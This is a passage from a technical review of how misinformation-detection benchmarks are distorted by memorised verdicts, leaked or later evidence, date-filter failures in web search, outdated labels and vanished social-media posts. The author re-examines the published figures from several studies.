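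The overturn rate is the share of items on which the detector's verdict changes. The SSA factor (for Semantic Sensitivity Amplifier) combines it with the loss in score, with both expressed as fractions:

SSA factor = (original score − score after replacement) × overturn rate × 100

To test the measure, Xu and colleagues contaminated Qwen3-30B by training it on benchmark items with their answers, mixed with other material. Its average score was 89.31 on the original items and 74.07 on the rewritten ones, and 33.99% of its verdicts changed. The SSA factor is therefore 0.1524 × 0.3399 × 100 = 5.18. They report that the same model without the extra training lost 4.90 points and changed 1.53% of its verdicts, which gives a factor of 0.08.

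That overturn rate can't be right as defined. Accuracy can't change by more than the share of verdicts that change, and the clean model's accuracy changed by an average of 7.9 points, up or down, across the six test settings. Its overturn rate must therefore have been at least 7.9%, which would make the factor at least 0.39. The contaminated model's factor is still 13 times as high, but that model was trained on the answers three times. A few fact-checks among trillions of words would leave a much weaker signal.

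The claims concern events in November 2025, after the clean model's release, so it can't have memorised the verdicts, yet it still lost 4.90 points. Some of its correct answers must have depended on background knowledge about real people and places, or the rewriting must have made some items harder. The factor can also miss real memorisation. With the latest evidence, the contaminated model classified 84.8% of the rewritten claims correctly, compared with 71.4% for the clean one, so it kept much of the benefit of seeing the answers even after the names were changed.

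### Asking the model about the benchmark

*DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group, tested models for knowledge of LIAR2, a newer version of LIAR with six truth ratings. The group wrote 20 questions for each of four levels of exposure.

| Level | What the model may have seen | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Material on the same subjects | Was or is Trump the US president? |
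| Information | Descriptions of the benchmark | How large are LIAR2's training and test sets? |
| Data | Items without labels | Complete the second half of a statement |
| Label | Items with labels | Say whether an obscure statement is false |

The researchers read the answers and recorded what share at each level indicated exposure. They then used a set of rules to combine the four shares into a contamination factor between 0 and 1, and adjusted each model's accuracy:

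adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − contamination factor)

Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 24.4% on LIAR2 and a factor of 0.570, which gives an adjusted accuracy of 10.5%. Random guessing among six ratings would get about 16.7%. Xu and colleagues caution that the adjusted figure isn't the model's true accuracy, but it seems unsuitable even for ranking models, because it puts Qwen2.5-7B below InstructLM-1.3B, a small model that showed no exposure and scored 15.6%, about the same as guessing. Knowing who was president counts as exposure, and the formula deducts the same proportion of correct answers whether or not exposure produced them.

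The factor also failed to register severe contamination in a model whose factor was already high. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B further on LIAR2's test items and labels, its accuracy rose to 45.7%, but its factor fell slightly, from 0.570 to 0.565. The same training raised InstructLM-1.3B's factor from 0 to 0.350. Asking a model about a benchmark's items and labels can show that it knows the benchmark, but its answers aren't a sound basis for correcting its score.

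### Claims newer than the model

A simpler precaution is to use only claims that fact-checkers examined after the model's training cutoff. Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2025) built ClaimReview2024+ for this purpose in *DEFAME*. It contains 300 English claims from fact-checks published between 1 November 2023 and 18 January 2025, after GPT-4o's cutoff in October 2023. They rewrote claims whose wording revealed the verdict and had a second annotator compare every item with the original article.

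They then compared GPT-4o alone with DEFAME, their system that uses GPT-4o to search for and assess evidence. The last row is calculated from the number of Refuted claims in each set.

| | AVeriTeC (development set) | ClaimReview2024+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 62.1% | 35.2% |
| DEFAME | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| Always "Refuted" | 61.0% | 43.0% |

GPT-4o's 27-point drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much it had memorised, because the two sets of claims differ in other ways. The new set has a smaller share of Refuted claims, so always answering "Refuted" scores 18 points lower on it. Nearly half of the new claims also come with an image, whereas AVeriTeC has only text. DEFAME lost less than a point despite the same changes, so access to evidence matters more on recent claims. One recent claim describes the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, being dragged into a car after he was shot in May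 2024. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, rejected the claim for lack of evidence, while DEFAME found news reports that confirmed it.

The protection lasts only until developers train on newer text. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gives 16 February 2026 as the latest training cutoff among the models it covers, more than a year after the last claim in ClaimReview2024+. For a model with that cutoff, the set offers no more protection than any older benchmark. The set remains valid for GPT-4o, but comparing GPT-4o with the newer model on it would favour the newer model.

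*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding new claims every quarter to a collection of 25,000 from 104 fact-checking organisations. A comparison then has to run every model on the same claims, all newer than the latest cutoff among those models. An older model's score from last year isn't comparable with a newer model's score from this year, since the claims may differ in difficulty.

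### Do scores fall after the cutoff?

If memorised verdicts contribute much to scores, models should do worse on claims from after their training cutoff. Published results are mixed. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.1% on items from before 2024 and 48.7% on those from 2025. On the 61,514 claims in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, a much larger collection, GPT-4o did better after its cutoff (80.5%) than before it (72.6%). The gap was larger for GPT-3.5 (79.8% after, 66.1% before).

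*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* offers several explanations for these improvements. Developers may have trained the models further on later material, new claims can be about old events, and models may rely partly on a claim's style, which doesn't depend on its date. Refusals may also explain the improvements. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of all claims, so its overall accuracy of 73.3% can only refer to those it answered. If it declined more of the difficult claims after its cutoff, its accuracy could have risen without the model getting better at classifying claims.

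He and colleagues cite two other comparisons, one with no abrupt drop and one with a drop only for true claims. A drop only for true claims would fit the results with hidden names, where Qwen mostly answered "False" when it could no longer recognise the subject. It would also be easy to miss in overall accuracy, because most fact-checked claims are false.

To avoid the differences in topic and class mix that also complicate chronological splits, He and colleagues compared 901 claims all published between October and December 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory. GPT-4o mini extracted the pieces of evidence from these fact-checks and from the professional ones. The researchers paired pieces from the two fact-checks of each claim to get the highest total similarity, then divided that total by the number of pieces in the professional one. They used three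 measures of similarity, each with its own threshold, and flagged a claim for a model if its scores exceeded all three thresholds.

Between 17.1% and 29.3% of the claims were flagged, depending on the model. Some were new claims about old facts, such as the claim that an English town had cancelled its New Year's fireworks to let a walrus sleep, which Scarborough did in 2022. Others could be settled by combining old facts, such as the November 2025 claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. He was born in 2006, and senators must be at least 30. A strict cutoff doesn't exclude such inferences. *Retrieved but Not Read* uses facts whose values changed after the cutoff and leaves out changes announced in advance, but a model without search still answered 24 of 103 questions correctly.

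All six models scored higher on their flagged claims than on the others when they ran as part of DEFAME with web search. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest gap in macro F1 (61.2 against 49.9), while GPT-5.2's gap of 4.9 points was not statistically significant. Two of the models whose searches the researchers analysed also tried fewer new angles on flagged claims. Qwen3.5, for example, changed direction 0.89 times per flagged claim, compared with 1.24 times on the others. Prior knowledge may have led it to the right evidence sooner. But well-documented facts are also easier to find on the web, so the flagged claims might have been easier even for a model that had never seen them.

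He and colleagues also report that the ranking changed, with Gemini 3.0 Flash best on flagged claims and GPT-5.2 best on the rest. This is weaker evidence, because each model had its own set of flagged claims and the top three scores on the rest were within 0.4 points. On the 154 claims that no measure flagged for any model, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first with 55.9 and GPT-5.2 second with 51.7. Only 19 of those claims were labelled Supported, so a few verdicts could change the order.

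### What counts as cheating

He et al. treat a claim as contaminated if the model already knows the evidence that fact-checkers used. That makes sense for testing whether a detector can find evidence, which is their main concern, but it is too broad as a definition of cheating. A detector in everyday use can legitimately know the minimum age for senators, as a human fact-checker would. That knowledge also helps with new claims, whereas a memorised verdict helps only when the same claim returns.

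Knowledge of how an event turned out is harder to classify. The training data of a 2024 model includes years of coverage of Kanye West's 2020 presidential run, whereas a fact-checker at the time had to look for his announcement. This gives the model an advantage it wouldn't have with this week's news, even if it hasn't memorised a verdict.

Hiding or replacing names removes all three kinds of knowledge at once, so we can't tell from a drop in score which of them the model was using. Removing only the memorised outcome from a model's internal representation is difficult too. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen's representation of each claim and restricted how many numbers it could use. With eight numbers, the share of variation in the outcome that could be predicted from them was 0.268, and macro F1 was 0.626. With two numbers, these fell to 0.086 and 0.582, and with one, to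 0.057 and 0.492. They concluded that the remaining information about the outcome overlaps with what the classifier needs for its verdict.

An auditor could test whether a model has memorised a verdict or learned the underlying facts by keeping the names in a claim and changing a detail that reverses the correct answer. One of the claims from late 2025 falsely says that UK residents over 60 can get a lifetime exemption from paying for a TV licence. The altered version could say that people over 75 who receive Pension Credit, a state benefit, can get a free licence, which is true. A model that only associates free TV licences with the verdict "false" would get the second version wrong, while one that has learned the rule would get both right. The altered claim must not have a published fact-check, or the model might have memorised that verdict too.

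## Evidence that gives away or postdates the verdict

Even if the verdict was absent from the pre-training data of the detector's language model, the evidence can contain it. Searching for a claim's wording often returns the article that debunks it, so the detector only has to copy that article's verdict.

### Repeated verdicts, later facts and earlier facts

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, set two requirements for evidence in a benchmark that is meant to test detectors on new misinformation. It must be sufficient, so that a person could justify the verdict from it. It must also be unleaked, which means that it contains no information that came into existence only after the fact-check. Three of their examples show how they apply the second requirement:

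| Claim | Evidence | Leaked? |
|---|---|---|
| The singer Merle Haggard left his entire estate to an LGBT group | A Pinterest page that attributes the story to "fake news reports" | Yes, because it repeats a verdict |
| Khloé Kardashian gave birth over Easter (refuted on 5 April 2018) | Reports of the actual birth on 12 April | Yes, because the fact is new |
| Coca-Cola's "Share a Coke" campaign includes a bottle for the KKK (2 March 2016) | A report of 30 March on the same matter that doesn't mention the false claim | No |

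The Coca-Cola report is newer than the claim, but it is harmless because it neither repeats a verdict nor depends on anything that happened after the claim was made. A page's date is therefore only a rough guide to the age of its information.

Glockner and colleagues count a page that refers to the fact-check as leaked even if it is a neutral overview with a title like "All claims from Person A", because a model may have learned that most of that person's claims are false.

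Point-in-time evidence includes only what had been published by the date of the claim. If a ministry responds to a claim two days later and a fact-checker then cites the response, the response meets the definition of unleaked evidence but isn't point-in-time evidence.

### Why unleaked counter-evidence is scarce

One false claim in the study is that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Fact-checkers refuted it by tracing it to the false premise that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Their article was probably the first document to contradict the claim, because nobody had any earlier reason to publish an explanation that vaccine production would not kill sharks.

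To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checks of 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 claims that depended on images, impostor messages or fake websites, and sorted the rest by the main way the fact-checkers had refuted them.

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the claim's basis was false or didn't support it | 35 |
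| Found evidence that contradicts the claim directly | 20 |
| Traced the claim to a source that isn't credible, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 |

For 49 of the 75 claims, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. For example, one claim gave illiteracy rates for women in Morocco. No comparable official statistics existed, and the fact-checkers rejected it because it relied on a decade-old document from the American aid agency USAID. Most verifiers instead look for evidence that directly contradicts a claim, but such evidence settled only 20 of the claims. Sorting the claims took some judgement because fact-checkers often combine several methods, but two of the researchers agreed on nine out of ten in a pilot.

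Removing leaked evidence from a benchmark can leave many items with no evidence to support their label. A verifier that correctly reports insufficient evidence would then lose points on every such item labelled Refuted.

### Leaked evidence in existing datasets

Glockner and colleagues also reviewed 16 fact-checking datasets. Six contained no real-world false claims, because their builders had written or altered the false claims. None of the other ten had evidence that was both sufficient and unleaked. LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop took their evidence from the fact-checks, so it was sufficient but leaked. Five had unleaked evidence that was often not enough to justify the label. The remaining three, including the widely used MultiFC, had both faults.

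The evidence in MultiFC consists of snippets from a Google search for each claim. Glockner and colleagues looked for leaks among its 16,244 false or misleading claims by checking whether a snippet came from one of 19 fact-checking sites and by searching for phrases such as "hoax", "debunk" and "snopes". They flagged evidence for 11,267 claims, about seven in ten.

They then checked samples by hand and found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 claims with flagged evidence, and for 32 of 100 claims without any, where the search had missed it. If those shares hold for all the claims, about 77% had leaked evidence. Only 15 of the 100 unflagged claims had unleaked evidence against them, as one would expect if direct counter-evidence is scarce.

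To find out whether detectors exploit the leaks, the researchers trained BERT to predict the verdict from the snippets alone, without the claim. On PolitiFact's claims, it was right 59.2% of the time when the evidence contained a flagged leak and 23.0% when it didn't. For Snopes, the figures were 67.6% and 53.7%. Because claims with and without leaks also differ in other ways, such as their mix of labels, the researchers took claims that had both kinds of snippet and tested BERT on each kind separately. On PolitiFact, the leaked snippets nearly doubled almost every score. On Snopes, they made little difference overall, because they mainly led BERT to answer "false", which was already the most common label.

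### Filtering by site, wording and content

The simplest filter blocks a list of fact-checking sites. Glockner and colleagues flagged 2,268 MultiFC claims only because of a phrase in the evidence. For at least some of these claims, a site filter would have missed all the leaked evidence, such as the Pinterest page about Merle Haggard. Filtering by phrase catches such pages but also removes legitimate ones. About 16% of the flagged snippets they checked were not leaked. Some concerned a different claim about the same event, and others were general complaints about "fake news".

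A trained classifier can use the whole text. In *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) assembled CREDULE, a collection of 91,632 articles from 2016 to 2022, divided about equally among fact-checks, articles from credible sources and articles from unreliable ones. They used it to train EVVER-Net, a network that sorts evidence into these classes so that only the credible pages reach the detector.

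| What EVVER-Net reads | Accuracy | Accuracy with a rating of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 79.5% | 91.5% |
| Full article | 89.0% | 94.4% |

The site ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, and they may make EVVER-Net look better than it is. CREDULE's articles are labelled "credible" or "unreliable" largely according to their publisher, so a publisher's rating is nearly the same as the label. Chrysidis and colleagues also don't report keeping each publisher's articles in a single split of the data, so the network may have learned to recognise some publishers.

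Chrysidis and colleagues then ran EVVER-Net on evidence that other researchers had collected from the web for two sets of captioned images. It classified 35.3% of the page titles in VERITE and 14.1% of those in NewsCLIPpings+ as fact-checks. These are rough estimates, since the network misclassifies one title in five on its own test data. A fact-check's title also doesn't always reveal the verdict, even if the article does. One example from Snopes is "Does This NASA Photo Show a 'Portal' and 'Wall' on Mars?" Chrysidis and colleagues didn't test how filtering changes detectors' scores.

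Removing unreliable pages can also remove evidence that helps refute a claim. In the study of 75 false claims, fact-checkers refuted 14 by tracing them to an unreliable source, such as a satirical article. A detector can't do this if the filter has removed the source. For this reason, Schlichtkrull and colleagues flagged search results from known sources of misinformation for AVeriTeC's annotators but still allowed their use, and the dataset contains 85 answers from flagged sources.

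A benchmark builder can keep a fact-check and remove only the sentences that reveal the verdict. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, had annotators do this for 3,000 PolitiFact articles, which took 20 to 25 minutes per article. They deleted 18 items that no longer contained enough information, and the remaining articles were about 18% shorter on average. Three small language models then rated the claims on a five-point scale, using either the original or the cleaned articles.

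| Accuracy | Original articles | Cleaned articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 34% |

Mistral came last with the original articles and first with the cleaned ones, so a comparison based on leaked evidence would have favoured the wrong model for new claims. Even the cleaned articles give the models some help, because a fact-checker who knew the answer selected the facts. For example, the cleaned article about a photo said to show a crash in Eminence, Indiana, still includes the fact that a photographer took it in Fort Worth, Texas, a year earlier. A detector checking a new claim would have to find such evidence itself.

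### AVeriTeC's safeguards and their gaps

Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed AVeriTeC to address these problems. Annotators could read the fact-check of a claim but couldn't cite it as evidence. They looked first at the documents that the fact-check linked to, and could also search Google for pages from before the claim. Another annotator, who hadn't seen the fact-check, then gave a verdict based only on the collected questions and answers. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they still differed, the claim was dropped. About a quarter of the claims went through a second round. The dataset is also split chronologically, because the evidence for a training claim could otherwise reveal the outcome of an earlier test claim.

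Schlichtkrull and colleagues call their protection against later evidence approximate. When annotators couldn't find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, which can be several days later, so the search could admit pages published after the claim. An incorrect claim date can do the same. The Griffith item described at the start of this report appears to be dated more than twenty months too late, so its search would have admitted pages from that whole period. The search also relied on Google's estimates of when pages were published, which are sometimes wrong.

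About 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had already checked the same claim. These articles may well be point-in-time evidence, but they give away the verdict, so a benchmark meant to test detectors on unchecked claims has to exclude them.

### Dating the evidence pages

AVeriTeC doesn't record when its evidence pages were published. It stores the address of each page and of a copy in the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine keeps dated snapshots of web pages. Lu and Setiawan tried to recover the publication dates for 5,565 answers on claims labelled Supported or Refuted. They opened the live page, or the archived copy when necessary, and looked for the following signals, from most to least reliable:

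| Signal | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the page's address, such as /2020/10/30/ | 533 | 9.6% |
| Publication date in the page's metadata | 1,603 | 28.8% |
| Other date in the metadata or a time tag | 96 | 1.7% |
| Time of the archive snapshot only | 2,252 | 40.5% |
| No date | 1,081 | 19.4% |

If a page had several dates, they took the earliest one from the most reliable signal available.

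An archive timestamp is only an upper bound on the date a page first appeared. For a claim from June 2020, a snapshot from May 2020 proves that the page was available in time, but a page with a snapshot from 2022 could date from 2015 or 2021. Schlichtkrull and colleagues archived the evidence pages while building the dataset, so many of the snapshots are newer than the claims. Lu and Setiawan counted a snapshot as proof only if it was taken on or before the date of the claim, which made a difference for just 27 claims that had no other usable evidence.

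The first three signals gave a publication date for 2,232 answers, and 419 of these (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim. Some of these later pages may be as harmless as the Coca-Cola report, so 18.8% isn't necessarily the share of answers that give away the verdict. Lu and Setiawan didn't check a sample of the dates by hand, so some may be wrong.

### How much the extra evidence raises accuracy

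To measure the effect on scores, Lu and Setiawan had Qwen3-14B judge each of 2,513 claims twice, with up to five pieces of evidence each time. It judged 84.4% of them correctly when the evidence could come from anything in AVeriTeC except fact-checking sites, and 78.2% when it was limited to point-in-time evidence, a gap of 6.3 points before rounding. Without any evidence, it judged 75.3% correctly.

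The gap reflects missing evidence as well as later evidence. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan couldn't date any evidence to before the claim, so they gave Qwen none in the point-in-time condition.

| Claims | Number | Point-in-time evidence | All evidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence identified | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some earlier evidence identified | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
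| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

The 6.3 points are the average of the two gaps, weighted by the number of claims:

(1,361 × 9.0 + 1,152 × 3.1) / 2,513 ≈ 6.3

The gap within the second group is 3.1 points. Because that group makes up 46% of the claims, it contributes only about 1.4 of the total 6.3 points, not the 3.1 that Lu and Setiawan describe as strict hindsight. The other 4.9 come from claims for which Qwen had some evidence in one condition and none in the other.

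Even in the second group, 3.1 points is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the point-in-time condition also excludes old pages whose dates can't be recovered. In the first group, hindsight can't be separated from missing evidence at all, because some of those claims may have had no evidence when they were made, while others had evidence that nobody could date.

Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on 5,537 claims from QuanTemp++, a benchmark of numerical claims, and the gap almost vanished, at 0.05 points. For 70.4% of these claims, Qwen received exactly the same evidence in both conditions, compared with 19.4% in AVeriTeC. The evidence in the unrestricted condition explains why:

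| Share of the evidence | AVeriTeC | QuanTemp++ |
|---|---|---|
| Available by the date of the claim | 31.9% | 90.8% |
| Published after the claim | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| Archived after the claim, publication date unknown | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| No date | 20.2% | 3.4% |

Lu and Setiawan attribute the difference between the benchmarks to the amount of later evidence, but the shares known to be later are similar, at 7.7% and 5.8%. The benchmarks differ far more in the share of evidence with no known publication date, which is 60.3% in AVeriTeC and 3.4% in QuanTemp++. Much of the AVeriTeC gap may therefore come from discarding old pages whose dates are unknown.

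Hindsight could still explain part of it. In AVeriTeC, 18.8% of the evidence pages with a known date postdate the claim. If the undated pages did so at the same rate, the overall share would be three times that in QuanTemp++. The comparison is also imperfect because most dates in QuanTemp++ come from page addresses and search results, and Lu and Setiawan had to discard some placeholder dates.

A better test would leave undated pages out of both conditions and vary only the pages known to have been published after the claim. The auditor could replace each of these with a page on the same subject published before the claim, to keep the amount of evidence the same.

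Later evidence helps only detectors that use evidence. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal representation. On 265 claims, it was 1.0 point less accurate with unrestricted evidence than with point-in-time evidence, apparently because it relied mostly on the claim. Unrestricted evidence would have favoured Qwen in a comparison with this classifier.

### Date filters in live search

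Detectors that search the live web need a date limit too, and developers usually rely on the one built into the search engine. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well such limits work, using 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. They searched for pages from before each question opened and retrieved about 100 per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo. They then used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check the pages for information from after the cutoff and rate how much it revealed.

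| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hints at the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's ratings matched those of human annotators on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. El Lahib and colleagues identified four ways in which later information gets past the filter:

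- **Updated pages.** A database of North Korean missile tests first appeared in 2017 and had since been updated with launches up to 2023.
- **Related articles.** A 2016 article had a list of newer stories beside it, one of which reported a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that there had been none by 2024.

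The leaks made forecasts look much more accurate. On 93 questions where at least one page revealed the answer, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with strong or complete leaks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. With no pages, the model scored 0.244, about the same as with clean pages. Because these questions were chosen for having a page that revealed the answer, the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

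The same faults can affect fact-checking, and El Lahib and colleagues point out that both AVeriTeC and DEFAME use date-limited search. Updated pages are also a problem for Lu and Setiawan's method, which would date the missile database to 2017 even if AVeriTeC's annotators had taken a later figure from it. The true share of late evidence could therefore be higher than 18.8%.

The percentages don't apply to fact-checked claims, however. A forecasting question is about something that hasn't happened yet, so any report of the outcome is a leak. Many fact-checked claims are about the past, and a page published later may contain only what was already known. But fact-checked claims also have articles written specifically to give the verdict, a source of leaks that most forecasting questions lack.

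El Lahib and colleagues recommend testing on dated snapshots of the web. For fact-checking, the snapshots would have to predate the claim. Saving pages after the claim, as in AVeriTeC, gives every detector the same evidence but also preserves anything added to them in the meantime.

Another approach is to check the content of each search result as well as its date. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, did this for 300 forecasting questions resolved between March and September 2026. After a date-limited search, a separate language model read each result and removed any that mentioned an event after the cutoff, or for which it couldn't tell. This model wasn't given the question or the answer, so it couldn't select results that pointed towards the right answer.

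To check for remaining leaks, Ma and colleagues had GPT 6.1 Sol examine 10,000 of the remaining results. It found 137 (1.37%) that reported events after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 of the others. With a sample of that size, the true rate among the others could be as high as 0.3%, which would add about 30 leaks.

Even a low rate of leaks per result can affect a fair number of answers. In a follow-up experiment with four models, filtering left an average of about seven results per attempt at a question. If leaks were spread evenly, about one attempt in ten would include at least one leak.

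In the follow-up, the four models scored between 12.7 and 16.4 points higher (out of 100) with only the date limit than with both the date limit and the content filter. As with the 6.3 points on AVeriTeC, this difference isn't purely the effect of leaks, because the content filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results and also removed schedules and predictions published before the cutoff.

A fact-checking benchmark could use the same kind of filter, but the filter would also have to remove fact-checks of the claim. If it checked only for later events, it would let through an article that calls the claim a hoax without mentioning any dates. To recognise fact-checks, the filter would need the claim as input, but not the label.

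## Claims and verdicts that go out of date

A label can be right when a benchmark's builders record it and wrong a few years later. Most benchmarks never change after publication, and researchers may keep using them for a decade.

### Four kinds of ageing

Sometimes the fact itself changes. "Joe Biden is the president of the United States" became true in January 2021 and false in January 2025. Populations, prices and laws also change.

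In other cases the fact stays the same but what people know about it changes. In September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan said on Fox News that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made. PolitiFact gave the claim its lowest rating, Pants on Fire, in an article by Funke (2020), *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*. On 17 May 2021 PolitiFact withdrew the article from its database because some of the article's sources had asserted that nobody could have manipulated the virus, and more people now disputed that. PolitiFact now called the claim unsupported by evidence and in dispute.

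Facebook changed its policy in the same month. Rosen (2020), a Facebook vice president, recorded the policy as it changed in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed*. In April 2020 Facebook was already removing harmful falsehoods about the virus, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures it, but it did not add the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to its removal list until 8 February 2021. It took that claim off the list on 26 May, California time. Neither organisation concluded that the virus came from a laboratory.

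Evidence goes out of date when posts disappear and web pages vanish or change, as happened with the database of missile tests in the previous section. A benchmark's topics can also stop resembling current misinformation. LIAR dates from 2017, so it contains nothing about COVID-19.

Only changes in the facts, or in what is known about them, cause correct answers to be scored as errors. If a benchmark labeled the claim that Biden is president "true" in 2022, a detector that searches the web in 2026 will find that he no longer is and answer "false", which doesn't match the label. A language model whose training data ends in 2023 will match it. A detector that uses the later coverage of the laboratory claim will also be marked wrong if the benchmark keeps PolitiFact's first verdict.

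### Auditing for outdated answers

An auditor can measure how many labels are out of date by flagging the items whose answers can change, looking up the current answers and reporting the share that no longer match the stored labels. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this for five question-answering benchmarks in *When Benchmarks Age*. The same method can be applied to misinformation datasets, but their percentages are only for those five benchmarks.

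The language model Qwen2.5-14B classified each question three times as time-sensitive or not, and the majority label was kept. A question counted as time-sensitive if it had a verifiable answer that events, new data or scientific progress could change. On 150 questions that people had also labelled, the model found every time-sensitive question and classified 90% of all the questions correctly.

On 18 and 19 July 2025 the researchers searched Wikipedia and then the wider web for current answers. Reviewers judged 89.5% of a sample of 105 answers accurate. Another language model then decided whether each stored answer stated the same fact as the current one. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

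| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Time-sensitive | Outdated | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 251 | 93 | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 450 | 287 | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 798 | 193 | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 160 | 59 | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 276 | 78 | 3.2% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the share of time-sensitive questions that are outdated, which ranges from 24% to 64% across five benchmarks. Outdated questions make up a much smaller share of all the questions in each benchmark, and that share depends more on the kind of question than on the benchmark's age. TriviaQA, the oldest of the five, has the lowest share.

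The published share of outdated answers in BoolQ can't be right. BoolQ's answers are all yes or no, so a model can match only one of the stored and present answers when they differ. If they differed on 63.8% of the time-sensitive questions, a model's two match rates could add up to at most 136%. GPT-4o mini matched the stored answer 73.3% of the time and the present one 77.8% of the time, a total of 151%, so the outdated share must be below 49%. The published share for Natural Questions, 24.2%, looks too low. GPT-4o mini matched exactly one of the two answers on 35.1% of the time-sensitive questions, which should happen only when the answers differ. Errors in the automatic comparison may explain both problems.

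Failed searches also inflate the count, since a wrong "present" answer will usually differ from the stored one. At the error rate in the sample, about 17 of the 160 answers for TruthfulQA would be wrong. Only 710 of the 25,705 questions have mismatches, so a person should read them all and also check whether each stored answer was ever right. If it wasn't, the item has an ordinary labelling error.

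Even a small share of outdated items can affect a comparison. These are the results of two models on TruthfulQA's 160 time-sensitive questions:

| | Matches the stored answer | Matches the present answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52 | 40 |

Scoring against current answers would give GPT-4o mini 25 more points and Llama 3 8B 12 fewer. Across all 817 questions, this would shift the gap between them by 4.5 percentage points in GPT-4o mini's favour.

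Outdated labels can be hard to notice when the evidence provided with them is equally old. Without the passage that BoolQ supplies with each question, GPT-4o mini matched the current answer 4.4 points more often than the stored one. With the passage, it matched the stored answer 14.9 points more often. Some of that shift reflects successful reading, since BoolQ began as a reading test. But a verifier that reads only a benchmark's own evidence will have the same advantage over a detector that searches today's web when both are scored against outdated labels.

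When labels come from fact-checking sites, the auditor can reopen the original articles and look for corrections. These need careful reading because an editor's note does not always change the verdict. PolitiFact added one to Kim (2021), *No, Dr. Anthony Fauci did not fund research tied to COVID-19 ‘creation’*, but kept the rating False. A program that treated every such note as a changed verdict would get this item wrong.

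### Lost posts and dead links

Twitter's rules allowed researchers to share large collections only as lists of post IDs, so anyone using such a dataset had to download the posts again and got only those that still existed. *Rumour Detection via News Propagation Dynamics and User Representation Learning* (2019) reports that 13.8% of the tweets in a rumour dataset were no longer available, while a similar dataset from Weibo was still complete.

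*This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) measured how quickly tweets disappear by collecting every tweet from particular seconds and then trying to download them again. After a day, 6.1% were gone, and after ten days, 10.8%. About half of all tweets were gone after ten years.

If tweets disappeared at random, a benchmark would only get smaller. Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, found some reassuring evidence. He tried to download 147 million tweets about 30 events again, up to four years after first collecting them, and 81.4% were still available. The text of the remaining tweets was still largely representative of the full collections, though details such as follower counts were not. But his events included the Super Bowl and St Patrick's Day, and all were from 2016 or earlier.

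Misinformation seems to disappear much faster. Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, used an archive that had saved tweets as they appeared, and checked in October 2021 which ones were still online. In a random sample from 2020, 61% of tweets were still online. The share was 70% for tweets about the iPhone but only 15% for tweets about the conspiracy theory QAnon, after Twitter had suspended 70,000 accounts that promoted it. Overall, suspensions were the main reason tweets disappeared.

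Losing posts from a dataset can change the mix of classes. Suppose a dataset has 500 true and 500 false posts, and 70% of the true ones survive but only 40% of the false ones. A later user gets 350 true posts and 200 false ones, and a program that always answers "true" now scores 64% instead of 50%. Two teams that download the dataset in different years will also test on different posts, so their scores aren't comparable.

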